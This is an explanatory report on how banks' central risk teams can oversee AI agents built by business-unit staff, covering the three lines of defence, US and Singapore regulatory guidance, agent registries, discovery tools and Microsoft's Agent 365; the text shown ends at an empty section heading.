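# Central risk governance of AI agents built by business units

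## Business-built agents and the job of a central risk function

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a database or an email account, observes the result and repeats. A business-built agent is one that a business unit's staff make and change themselves, usually with a low-code tool, which replaces programming with menus and plain-language instructions. Some large firms now have thousands of these agents. Banks and many other large firms have a central risk function, a team independent of the business units that sets risk rules for the whole firm and checks that the units follow them. These teams developed their methods for systems that were few and changed slowly.

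### What makes software an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, treats a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop. In the loop it describes, the model plans, and a layer of software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. "Planning" here means output that would look like planning if a person had produced it, whether or not the model understands it.

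Suppose a customer writes to her bank that a shop charged her card twice. A chatbot drafts a reply, and a clerk does everything else. A fixed workflow extracts the date and the amount and puts the case in a queue. It may use a language model to read the letter, but a designer set the order of the steps in advance. An agent with access to the payment records searches for the two charges, finds only one, looks for a second that is still pending, and then drafts a refund or a refusal depending on the result. Nobody set that sequence in advance, so a risk reviewer who has read the agent's instructions still does not know which actions it will take.

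Firms' own counts do not separate agents from chatbots. OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025) reports that staff at the Spanish bank BBVA have made more than 20,000 custom GPTs and frequently use around 4,000 of them. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with stored instructions and files, and one that only answers questions from a manual is a chatbot. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* applies a stricter standard, calling most current deployments "agentish at best" because they consist of a language model with standing instructions and a few tools. But a model with a few tools can already run the loop and change a customer's record, so a firm that reserved the word "agent" for fully autonomous workers would leave out software it ought to watch. A tool's category can also change. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*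 (2026) describes the company's new agents as an evolution of GPTs and promises an easy conversion from one to the other.

### How an employee builds one

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes how an employee builds an agent. She types a description of the job and corrects the resulting draft plan. She attaches files, connects apps such as SharePoint, Google Drive or Slack, and tries the agent on a sample request. She then chooses whether to keep it to herself, share it with anyone in the firm who has the link, or offer it to everyone through a company directory. She can schedule it to run with nobody present. Microsoft says a similar tool in Copilot needs no coding skills and produces an agent in a few minutes. It allows the builder to write up to 8,000 characters of instructions (a few pages) and attach up to 20 knowledge sources.

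Two of the settings carry most of the risk. One is the account through which the agent reaches company systems. Each user can sign in separately, or the agent can use a single shared connection. If the builder uses her own account for the shared connection, colleagues who run the agent may see her data and act in her name. OpenAI therefore recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual. The other setting controls whether the agent asks for permission before write actions, meaning those that send, edit, post or delete something. By default it asks each time, but for some apps the builder can change this to "never ask".

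Administrators can decide which employees may build agents and, separately, which may publish them to colleagues. Within those limits, employees no longer need a technical department to build an agent. At the software company Rippling, a sales consultant built one without engineers that researches accounts, summarises sales calls and posts briefings to the team's Slack channel. This account comes from a customer OpenAI chose to quote at the product's launch, but it is easy to believe given the procedure for building an agent.

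### The old order reversed

According to Infosys' *How enterprises can control AI agent sprawl*, for decades business teams stated what they needed, IT teams built or bought it, and governance teams assessed security, compliance and business fit before anyone used it. Because a project needed a budget, developers and a release date, risk staff heard about it while they could still stop it. An employee with an agent builder needs none of these, so her agent may run for weeks before anyone outside her team learns that it exists.

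An agent may also be discarded before it can be approved. In Fortune's *How BNY's new AI tool Eliza is minting an army* (2024), Victor O'Laughlen, a managing director at the American bank BNY, asked why anyone would research a question for five hours when they could load the documents into an agent in two minutes, get the answer and throw the agent away. Even the consumer healthcare company that Infosys cites as a success takes a week to approve AI projects, down from two or three.

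A firm could return to the old arrangement by forbidding staff to build agents. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, advises against this, arguing that employees who cannot use the approved tools will turn to unapproved ones, whose use the firm cannot see. BBVA's managers gave the same reason for offering their staff an approved tool.

By December 2025, 20,000 BNY employees were building agents, according to OpenAI (2025), and Forrester puts the share of staff who have built one at more than a third. Microsoft tracks over 500,000 agents internally. The most widely circulated forecast is Gartner's prediction in April 2026 that an average Fortune 500 company would use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025.

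That is a ten-thousandfold rise in three years, and Gartner sells advice on managing it. The starting point is also hard to reconcile with 20,000 builders at BNY alone in the same year. Either Gartner counts far more strictly than BNY does, or it averages over many firms that had hardly begun. The forecast is good evidence that the number of agents will rise, but poor evidence of how much. Even a few thousand agents, far fewer than the 150,000 forecast, are enough to put a central team in difficulty.

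### The three lines and independent challenge

Banks commonly divide risk work into three lines. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted this arrangement, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) later made it popular worldwide. In the IIA's 2020 version, the first line is the people who provide the firm's products and manage the associated risks. The second line supplies expertise, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the institute revised the text in July 2026 but kept this core structure.

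An invented bank, the example bank, shows who does what. It has three product lines (current accounts, cards and home loans), 3,000 agents in its registry (the firm's central record of agents), and a central agent-risk team of 12. Suppose a clerk in cards builds an agent that refunds double charges. The head of card disputes, who is in the first line, wants quicker refunds. She decides that the agent may pay up to £50 without approval, and she is accountable if the money goes to the wrong people. The agent-risk team, which is the second line, asks why she chose £50, what happens when one customer files ten claims for £49, and who reads the log. Months later, the auditors sample the refunds and check whether the cap held and whether the risk team asked its questions.

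The question about the £49 claims is an example of independent challenge. Someone who gains nothing from the agent, and whose pay and promotion do not depend on the head of disputes, tests the reasons for her decision and can escalate the matter if the answers are poor. Oliver Wyman (2015), a consultancy, gives the usual argument for it, which is that people who take risks tend to be optimists with short horizons and share in the gains more fully than in the losses. The consultancy also says that those who benefit from a risk should be accountable for it. Challenge therefore leaves responsibility with the head of disputes, even if the refunds go wrong after the risk team has reviewed her agent.

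The IIA acknowledges that second-line staff take part in management's decisions, so they are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line. The 12 specialists at the example bank can be independent of the cards business, but they still work for the chief executive, who wants more agents.

There is some debate about whether this division still works for agents. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, thinks it does, provided the business can say in plain English where the system stops and a person must decide, and the second line turns its principles into thresholds, triggers and required evidence. Serine co-founded a company in the field, but the conditions are sensible. They are harder to meet now, because when IT built the software, somebody had to write down what it was for and where it stopped. The clerk in cards only had to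 type a paragraph and press a button, and the first line now both develops the agent and owns its risk.

### Three ways to organise oversight

A firm can put all oversight in one central team, leave it to the business units, or have that team write the rules and a designated lead in each unit apply them.

Full centralisation gives the firm one standard, one list of agents and reviewers who are independent of the people they review, but a central team can review only so many agents. Nick Koleits, a consultant at the Australian firm Mantel, says such a team also seldom knows the business process well enough to judge an agent built for it. Hiring more reviewers may not help much. In a survey by Infosys, companies whose responsible-AI teams had more than 25 members handled about 24% more projects than those with five to 25. Yet the share of successful deployments fell from 24% to 21% as teams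 grew, and the companies with the largest teams lost 16% more money to misbehaving AI. Infosys, which sells IT services, recommends automated checks as the remedy. Team size may not be the cause of these results, however, because companies that attempt more, and riskier, AI projects are likely to hire bigger teams.

Devolved oversight is fast, and the people who judge an agent understand the work it does. IBRS's *AI as the Engine of the Innovation Economy* recommends it for conglomerates whose divisions serve very different markets and already govern themselves well. It suits a retail bank poorly, because the cards and home-loan businesses share many customers, and if each sets its own standard, nobody checks the combined effect of their agents on a customer. Koleits also objects that the model assumes AI expertise in every unit, which large organisations do not have. In his hypothetical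 example, a team's home-made tool screens grant applications for six months without review, until a budget shortfall reveals that a missing condition has let ineligible applicants through.

Central rules with local leads, often called the federated or hub-and-spoke model, is the most common choice today, according to Verdantix's *Strategic Focus*. It is meant to let units move quickly under a common standard. But Koleits calls it the most insidious of the three models, because most organisations drift into it without settling who reviews an agent's logic before it goes live or who is accountable afterwards, and so have governance in appearance only. He would keep risk appetite, approval thresholds and non-negotiable limits at the centre, and let the units design the work. A second difficulty is that a local lead who reports to the head of cards belongs to the first of the three lines, so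 her approval of a cards agent is not independent challenge, however careful she is. Someone from the centre still has to test a share of her decisions.

Nobody in this debate has measured the three arrangements against each other, and much of the evidence comes from firms that sell advice. At a roundtable held by the law firm Loeb, participants from both centralised and federated organisations named slow review and approval as a main source of friction (Loeb, 2026), which suggests that the centre is not the only cause of delay. Local leads who examine every agent by hand also create queues. Even so, once a firm has thousands of agents, only the third arrangement offers both enough people and a common standard, provided that the firm writes down who decides what.

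BNY has moved partly in this direction. Cross-disciplinary boards review new AI uses, about 125 of which were live in late 2025, while the bank's 20,000 agent builders create and run their agents on a shared platform called Eliza. According to OpenAI, the bank first let employees build agents only for themselves, and later allowed certain teams and roles to share them with up to ten colleagues. A limit like this applies to every agent without a reviewer having to read any of them.

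At the example bank, each of the 12 specialists is responsible for 250 agents. If all 12 worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing else, each agent would get a little over six hours of attention a year, covering its first review and all later changes. With 150,000 agents, each would get less than eight minutes. What can a central team oversee when staff create, edit and discard agents without asking it? Which controls can achieve what reading each agent cannot? Who is accountable when agents cause harm, especially when the agents belong to different product lines and each did what its owner intended?

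## Models, spreadsheets and agents: what the rules cover

Banks have rules for models, which are statistical methods that produce estimates such as the chance that a borrower will default. They also have rules for user-built tools, the spreadsheets and small databases that staff make for their own work. How much checking an agent gets depends on whether either set of rules applies to it. If the refund agent in the example bank's cards business is a model, specialists independent of its builder should normally test it before its first use. If it is a user-built tool, the cards business records it, restricts who may edit it and asks a second person to check it. If it is neither, the bank applies its general rules for software, which are usually written for programs that a professional team has built and tested before release.

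### The spreadsheet precedent

Spreadsheets let office staff write their own software decades before agents did. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes how people mistype data, enter a wrong formula or make mistakes when they combine several files, and how each new user can add errors as a spreadsheet is passed around the company. An agent that colleagues copy and adapt can pick up errors in the same way.

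The best-known case is the "London Whale" affair of 2012, in which JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The office monitored the position using value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period in all but the worst few per cent of cases. In January 2012 it exceeded its value-at-risk limit four days in a row, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January it adopted a new model, which immediately appeared to halve the figure. The bank soon found that it had implemented the new model incorrectly, and went back to the old one.

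In its own account, published in January 2013, JPMorgan said it had found a formula error in the spreadsheet that calculated the office's value at risk, Treasury & Risk reported. The modeller had meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet would have recorded a change of 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). The error made markets look calmer than they were, so the value at risk was too low.

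The formula did not create the losing position, and the bank blamed it only in part. Traders and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures and limits in the same months.

A risk committee had reviewed and approved the model, according to CFO, a publication for finance executives, although some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. The Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses found that the model's developer also ran it, and that it depended on someone uploading trading data by hand every day. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which quotes that passage, adds that the bank's main regulator called the implementation "shocking". A committee that approves a design learns little about the formulas and data that people later put into the working file. Similarly, the agent that staff actually run can differ from the description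 that a risk team approved.

Banks manage such tools under end-user computing policies. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, told large banks that relied on spreadsheets for risk data to have such policies. A typical policy requires staff to register any spreadsheet that feeds an important decision, rank it by the damage an error could do, restrict who can change it and keep earlier versions. Someone other than the builder then checks the formulas.

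Most spreadsheet controls carry over to agents. A bank can register an agent, limit who edits it and keep its old versions. Formula checks do not carry over, because an agent's instructions do not determine which steps it will take. With a spreadsheet, a reviewer can read a cell's calculation and know that the same inputs will always give the same result. An agent on a schedule can also alter customer records overnight, while a spreadsheet does nothing until somebody opens it.

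### The American guidance on models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance's central requirement was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the competence, incentives and influence to get a model changed. The guidance was sound and had been in place for nine months when JPMorgan switched to its new value-at-risk model, but that did not ensure the bank followed it.

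On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the guidance expressly excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and rule-based software not based on such theory.

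Under this definition, the type of calculation determines whether something is a model, whatever program it runs in. A spreadsheet that adds up branch costs is not a model, and neither is a rule that blocks a card after three wrong PINs. JPMorgan's value-at-risk calculation would be a model even though it ran in a spreadsheet, because it used statistical theory to estimate a loss. It was also a user-built tool because of how people made and maintained it, and a bank that applied only one of these labels would have missed part of what went wrong.

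Once something counts as a model, the amount of checking depends on its materiality, which has two parts. Exposure is how much of the bank's business rests on the output, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the output is for, and models that help to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk rank higher. For an immaterial model a bank may only need to know that it exists, monitor how it performs and watch for conditions that would make it material. For a material one, the agencies describe validation, which has three components:

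- conceptual soundness: an assessment of the design, assumptions, data and developmental tests
- outcomes analysis: a comparison of the model's outputs with what later happened
- ongoing monitoring: regular checks that the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change

Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or watching it more closely until someone has validated it. They still ask for effective challenge by people with enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

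The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or unsafe practices.

The guidance mentions agents only in a footnote, where the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from its scope. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code, as language models do. The agencies add that a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to determine suitable controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance does not cover. A bank whose agent pays out refunds therefore still has to decide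 what controls it needs, without a federal standard written for the purpose.

The agencies leave agents out because agents are novel. They do not argue that agents fail the definition of a model, and even call them "models", so a later version could include them. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request gathers comments and imposes no duties.

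The guidance covers conventional machine learning but not agents, which is awkward when an agent acts on a conventional model's output. Suppose that an agent in the example bank's home-loans business sends an applicant's details to a credit model, receives a default probability of 4% and decides whether to ask for more documents, offer a smaller loan or pass the case to a person. The bank has detailed guidance for checking the 4%, but only the footnote's general sentence for what the agent does with it. In SR 26-2, the agencies do advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. If the credit model's developers built it to inform human underwriters, the bank should therefore analyze it further when giving its scores to an agent.

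### Singapore's guidelines on all AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, took the opposite approach to scope. On 7 October 2026 it issued Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management that apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents. The guidelines therefore apply to a Singaporean bank's agent whether or not it counts as a model.

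MAS sets out four expectations, which Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises:

- Firms should strengthen oversight of AI risks, with clear accountabilities.
- They should identify, assess and manage those risks across the whole life of an AI system.
- They should manage the risks of AI that comes from third parties.
- They should apply all of this in proportion to the risk.

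The oversight expectation applies to the board and senior management, who should set the firm's appetite for AI risk and the frameworks, policies and procedures that follow from it, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026). The third-party expectation matters for business-built agents because the employee usually writes only the instructions, while a vendor supplies the language model and often the agent builder. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, whoever developed, operates or provides it. If an agent issued a wrong refund, the bank would be responsible even if the vendor's language model caused the error.

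Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and on risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on AI life cycle controls and the firm's capabilities by 7 October 2028. The order is sensible, since a firm can hardly control how staff build and change its AI before it has decided who is accountable and has a system for finding the risks. But agents already in use may run for up to two years before the later expectations apply.

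MAS also intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. Until then, firms have general duties but little that is specific to an agent's permissions or edits, apart from voluntary material such as the MindForge toolkit, which includes a method for rating AI risks. MAS guidelines are not law, and firms face no penalty for departing from them, but MAS may consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses how risky the firm is.

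During the consultation on the draft, ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities and financial firms in Asia, argued for treating AI largely as the technology it runs on. It asked MAS to base oversight on context, use and impact, and to rely on existing frameworks such as MAS's technology risk guidelines. It warned that firms would otherwise run duplicate processes, especially where AI tools are part of services that are not mainly about AI. ASIFMA's members would have to pay for those processes, but the complaint has substance. If a video-call service adds an automatic summary, a separate AI assessment may add little to the bank's ordinary software review. The argument is weaker for business-built agents, because a firm approves ordinary software before installing it, and an employee can create a dozen agents inside a product that passed review a year ago.

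### Whether an agent is a model

The guidance in both countries leaves a bank free to run agents through the process it already has for models. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Model risk is the danger of loss from relying on output that is wrong, or from using sound output for the wrong purpose.
2. A language model is a statistical method. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and an agent's plans and actions come from those computations.
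3. An agent can therefore fail as a credit model can, through error or through misuse.
4. The remedies that banks developed for models, among them a written purpose, testing, independent challenge and monitoring, work whatever statistical technique is inside.

If all four are true, the bank needs no separate regime, and it already employs people who know how to doubt a statistical system.

Even without the footnote, the definition in SR 26-2 is hard to apply to the refund agent. It covers methods that produce quantitative estimates, and the agent produces a search, a letter and a payment. Probabilities lie behind each of these, but if that made them estimates, a chatbot's greeting would be an estimate too. It is better to concede that the wording doesn't fit and appeal to the definition's purpose, because a bank that relies on uncertain output needs to know how often the output is wrong,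 whether it is a figure or a sentence.

Finding that out is harder for an agent, because there is no fixed output to validate. Validators of a credit model can compare thousands of predictions with the record of who repaid. An agent that receives the same letter twice may take different steps each time, and often nobody has recorded what the right steps were. But validators can measure an error rate across many cases. Suppose the example bank gives its refund agent 300 old disputes with known answers and it makes no wrong payment. An agent that was wrong 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99 to the power of 300), so the team can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. Even at a rate just under 1%, an agent that handles 20,000 disputes a year would get nearly 200 wrong. The calculation also assumes that new disputes resemble the old ones, and a customer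 who words a complaint to mislead the agent breaks that assumption.

Constant editing is a more serious objection, because a test result applies only to the version that the team tested. If staff at the example bank changed each of their 3,000 agents once a month, they would make 36,000 changes a year. Even if the 12 specialists spent all of their 1,600 hours each on these changes, they would have 32 minutes per change, which is too little time to run and mark 300 disputes.

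Defenders of the model-risk approach have two answers. First, the agencies already let the timing and depth of validation vary with materiality and with the frequency and scope of changes, so a bank need not revalidate a meeting summariser because its owner changed the greeting. Second, the agents share many of their risks. The 3,000 agents may run on one or two vendors' language models, which the team can test once for everyone, and SR 26-2 asks banks to validate vendor products and to consider the aggregate risk when many models share data or assumptions. Both answers are sound, but they require the team to know which agents are immaterial and which edits are trivial. The builder is best placed to tell the team this, but also has an incentive to avoid a review.

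The most serious objection is that agents take actions, whereas a credit model produces an estimate and a person or a fixed rule decides what to do about it. Some banks let a score trigger an automatic refusal, but even then a designer has linked each range of scores to one of a few outcomes in advance, and validators can list them all. An agent chooses among everything its tools allow, so the harm it can do depends on its permissions as much as on its accuracy. A refund agent that errs in 1% of cases is a nuisance if it only drafts payments for a clerk to approve, but it could be a disaster if it can pay any amount itself. Exposure and purpose capture part of this difference, because a bank can rate the agent that makes payments as more material. However, a higher rating brings more testing, and that agent needs a cap on what it can pay.

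The third premise fails because agents can go wrong not only through error and misuse, but also by taking an action that nobody expected them to be able to take. The model-risk process has practices worth borrowing, especially independent challenge and the requirement for a written purpose. But it cannot be a bank's only control over agents, because it has no settled way to limit what a system may do after approval.

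A bank can avoid most of the dispute by asking what each agent does. At the example bank, one home-loans agent reads payslips and estimates an applicant's annual income. Staff can compare that number with tax records, so there is little harm in treating the agent as a model, even if the footnote excludes it. An agent in current accounts that turns a manager's meeting notes into a task list is closer to a spreadsheet, and an entry in the registry with a named owner is probably enough. The refund agent in cards is not clearly either. The bank can test its error rate, as it would for a model, and keep its old versions, as it would for a spreadsheet. But the most important safeguard is the £50 cap, which comes from neither set of controls and is more like the spending limit a manager sets for a new member of staff.

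## Knowing which agents exist

The £50 cap on the refund agent is little use if a clerk has built a second refund agent that the example bank doesn't know about. Risk staff use the registry, the firm's central record of its agents, to choose which ones to review, and to find out whom to call or what to switch off when something goes wrong. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence*, the documentation for a registry that the company sells, describes that registry as a unified inventory of all agents operating in the organisation. Listing all of them is difficult because staff can create an agent in minutes without telling anyone, and because it is not obvious what counts as one agent.

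### What one entry holds

An entry should let a risk specialist who has never seen the agent work out what it could do and who answers for it. At the example bank, the refund agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refund agent | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of card disputes, with her deputy as second owner | To know who must answer for the agent |
| Purpose | Refund customers whom a shop has charged twice | To notice when staff use it for something else |
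| Permissions | Read card payments; pay refunds of up to £50 | To work out the worst it could do |
| Data | Customers' letters, names, addresses and card payments | To apply privacy rules |
| Tools | Payment search, refund system, email | To find every agent that uses a faulty system |
| Model | Vendor, name and version of the language model | To find every agent affected when the vendor changes it |
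| Users | 40 clerks in card disputes | To know whom a fault would affect |
| Status | Live; last edited 9 June; owner last confirmed 1 September | To separate working agents from abandoned ones |
| Links | Takes cases from a complaints agent; asks an address agent in current accounts | To trace an error from one agent to the next |

An inventory of agents needs separate fields for tools and permissions. Two agents may both have an email tool, but one that can only save drafts is much less dangerous than one that can send emails. Software can fill in most of the other fields by copying the agent's settings. It cannot reliably fill in the agent's purpose, because the agent's instructions describe what it does and may leave out why the business wanted it.

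The registry also needs a history of changes to each agent. In slides from April, Microsoft (2026) says that its own IT department's inventory must at least show who created or modified each item, when and where they did so, and what changed, and that the data must be live. Without such a history, if staff edited an agent in June, an auditor investigating a wrong refund from May would find only the edited version.

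Governance specialists ask for much the same information. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) combines a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance with interviews of ten practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Almost all the interviewees agreed that a registry has to come first. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one of them said. They also wanted an "agent card" for each agent, a standard summary similar to a nutrition label. The card would list the agent's owner, developer, inputs, outputs, abilities, expected behaviour, risk assessment and degree of autonomy, and the tools and other agents it interacts with.

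The card would also hold evidence of least privilege, which means that the agent can reach only what its task requires. An interviewee in healthcare worried that someone not cleared to see patient records could see them through an agent that a cleared colleague had built and shared. A reviewer would find this problem only by comparing the agent's users with its data, so the registry has to list both.

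To show the links, the interviewees asked for dependency graphs, which have a point for each agent or tool and an arrow for each connection. At the example bank, the complaints agent passes cases to the refund agent, which gets the mailing address for the letter from the address agent. If the address agent starts returning old addresses, a specialist can follow the graph to the refund agent and then to the complaints agent. She can build the graph from the agents' settings or from their logs. Settings show every connection an agent could make, while logs show only those it has made, so a graph built from logs may miss a rarely used link to the payment system.

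Elsayed and Jones designed a sample card for a security-monitoring agent but did not test whether cards or graphs prevent harm. Ten interviews can show what some specialists want, but not how common their views are. The paper's survey figures concern other controls, such as automated safeguards that block rule-breaking agents, which about 80% of the executives rated as critical or highly critical. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank its experts for insights that informed the paper. The company could benefit from their suggestion that software should generate the cards from platform data, but the suggestion is right, because cards that busy staff have to update by hand will soon be out of date.

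### What counts as one agent

A workable rule, which settles most of the hard cases, is to give an entry to anything the firm can change or switch off separately.

Suppose a manager in home loans copies the refund agent and adapts it to return valuation fees. A later correction to the original does not reach the copy, and switching off one leaves the other running. They are two agents and need two entries, with a link recording which was copied from the other. If the cards team finds a mistake in the refund agent's instructions, the bank can use the link to find the copy, which probably contains the same mistake. Separate entries also reveal duplication. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists duplication among the usual patterns in firms with several business units, where each unit builds its own version of a common agent, such as one for procurement. Microsoft gives the example of two teams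 that each build an agent to answer questions about personnel policy, so employees cannot tell which one is authoritative.

If three departments share an agent and all use the same instructions and settings, the bank should make one entry for it, since an edit changes the agent for everyone. The entry needs one owner and three groups in the users field. If the agent signs in as whoever is using it, its access varies from person to person, and the permissions field should record the widest access any user gives it. But if each department has its own settings, so that the cards department can raise a payment limit without affecting home loans, the bank should make three entries.

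An agent in bought software gets an entry because the bank can usually turn it off, even if the bank can't read its instructions and the vendor may change them overnight. The owner is the manager who chose to turn it on. A product that contains AI but no agent doesn't need an entry. An automatic meeting summary, for example, is not an agent, because it takes no actions and runs no loop. A customer-service package needs an entry if it includes an agent that runs in a loop and can change a customer's address. If staff can set up several such agents within the package, each needs its own entry.

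The rule works less well for temporary sub-agents. An agent may start a helper to search one set of files, take its answer and end it seconds later. Somebody could stop the helper separately, but it would be gone before anyone had read its entry. If each of the bank's 3,000 agents started ten helpers a day, the registry would gain 30,000 useless entries daily. It is better to state in the parent agent's entry that it can start helpers and the maximum permissions they can have, and to record individual helpers only in the activity log. A helper that keeps running after its task is done, or that other agents begin to call, has become an agent and needs its own entry.

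Two firms with identical software could count very different numbers of agents if they decide these cases differently, so comparing firms' counts means little unless they publish their rules.

### Registration and discovery

The simplest way to fill a registry is to require builders to register their agents. Builders know what an agent is for and who asked for it, and the registration form can require a named owner. But some employees may not know about the rule, or may avoid registering because they expect a review. Others will not bother for an agent they plan to discard the same day. Even accurate entries go out of date when builders change an agent and forget to update its entry.

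Automatic discovery does not depend on the builder's cooperation. The most detailed source is the platform on which staff build agents, since it stores each agent's settings and editing history. But each platform records only its own agents, so a firm whose sales and data teams use different vendors' platforms has two lists. Vendors are starting to combine these lists. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes how Microsoft's registry could import agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds, initially as a preview. A footnote adds that the detail available varies with the source platform and with how the builder made and registered the agent, so some entries have only a few fields. By November, Microsoft (2026) was extending the connections to agents in Salesforce, Databricks, SAP and other business software, again with capabilities that vary by platform.

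Identity systems, which record the accounts that people and software use to sign in, are a second source. They show which company systems an agent's account can access, whatever platform the agent runs on, but they can't distinguish an agent that has no account of its own. According to Elsayed and Jones, agents in large firms usually run with their creator's access, so when an agent reads customer files at 3 a.m., the sign-in records appear to show an employee working late. Giving each agent its own identity solves this problem, but only for agents the firm has already found.

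Network logs can reveal unapproved tools because they record which of the firm's computers contact a language-model vendor. They show little of what the software on those computers is doing, so a chatbot and an agent can look alike. They also miss agents in bought software, where the vendor's servers contact the model, and models that run entirely on a laptop. To find models running on laptops, the firm has to inspect the devices. Pozin and Baroudi wrote in May that Microsoft's tool for this detected only one local agent, OpenClaw, on Windows machines, with support for others planned.

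Discovery software is better at establishing that an agent exists and what it can reach, while the agent's builder is better at explaining why. The bank should let the software create the registry entry and fill in what it can, then ask the builder for the agent's purpose and owner. When a scan finds an agent that isn't in the registry, the risk team knows what to ask about and whom to ask.

### How Microsoft tracks its own agents

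Microsoft has published the fullest account of how a large firm keeps track of its AI agents. The company sells the product described in the account, Agent 365, for $15 per user per month, so it has a strong incentive to present its own experience as a success. The account is still useful because it includes details that marketing material would leave out.

When Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025, it reported David Johnson of its IT department as saying that the company had more than 100,000 agents. On 9 March 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* put the number at more than 500,000. The IT department's slides of 21 April give "500k+" as the total for enabled apps and agents together, so the March figure may include some ordinary apps. In August, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent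 Explosion* reported only "hundreds of thousands".

The count rose fivefold in about four months. Staff were certainly building agents quickly, but the IT department was also adopting a new tool for finding them, and Microsoft said in March that it "now" had visibility into 500,000. Some of the increase may be agents that already existed but hadn't been counted before.

Most of these agents do very little. Microsoft said in March that its agents had produced more than 65,000 responses a day over the previous 28 days. That is about 1.8 million in total, or three to four per agent. A few popular agents must account for many of these, so a typical agent probably produced fewer. By August a single agent, Cowork, had 58,000 active users, according to Redmond Channel Partner. A central team with limited time would learn more from reviewing Cowork carefully than from thousands of entries for agents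 that nobody has opened since they were built.

Redmond Channel Partner reports that Agent 365 automatically collects each agent's owner, the platform it was built on, where it was published, its intended users and its lifecycle stage. It gathers these details from several Microsoft tools and some outside platforms. The IT department then checks the inventory for accuracy and raises discrepancies with the product teams. Administrators can use the inventory to find agents that are ownerless, unused, duplicated or spreading unusually fast.

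Microsoft's rules on owners depend on how powerful an agent is. Its general policy requires two owners for every agent, at least one of them a full-time employee, but the April slides exempt the simplest agents, those with no files or actions, because someone else can take them over with little risk. When a builder shares an agent with embedded files, the company asks for a second owner. According to *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, Microsoft relies on attestation for agents that belong to teams, in which someone formally confirms that the agent, or the workspace that contains it, still has an accountable owner and follows the rules. New agents from professional developers go through a separate registration system and must comply with policy within 14 days.

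When an employee leaves, Microsoft deletes their personal agents, as it would their other personal apps. It generally deletes any agent that has no owner or breaks policy. Agents in personal workspaces can also expire if nobody uses them, and a team's agent expires if nobody confirms that it is still needed. But the product can also transfer ownerless agents to a new owner automatically, which Pozin and Baroudi list among its first standard rules.

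If the builder of the example bank's address agent resigns and the bank deletes the agent, the refund agent in cards may stop working. If the bank gives the address agent to a colleague, it keeps its access to customer records under someone who may not understand it. A sensible order is to suspend the agent, check its links for other agents that depend on it, and then either find a willing owner or delete it. The bank should keep the entry and logs even after deleting the agent, because a customer may complain months later about something it did.

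Much of Microsoft's system was unfinished when the company described it. In April the slides rated the existing monitoring as having "partial blind spots" and listed the automated rules for some types of agent as still to be decided. In August the company acknowledged that its way of working with Agent 365 was still developing. The guide and the slides give no figures for how many agents Microsoft has deleted or how many owners have confirmed theirs. A confirmation also doesn't prove much on its own, because an owner can click "yes" without opening the agent.

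### Evidence that governance reduces sprawl

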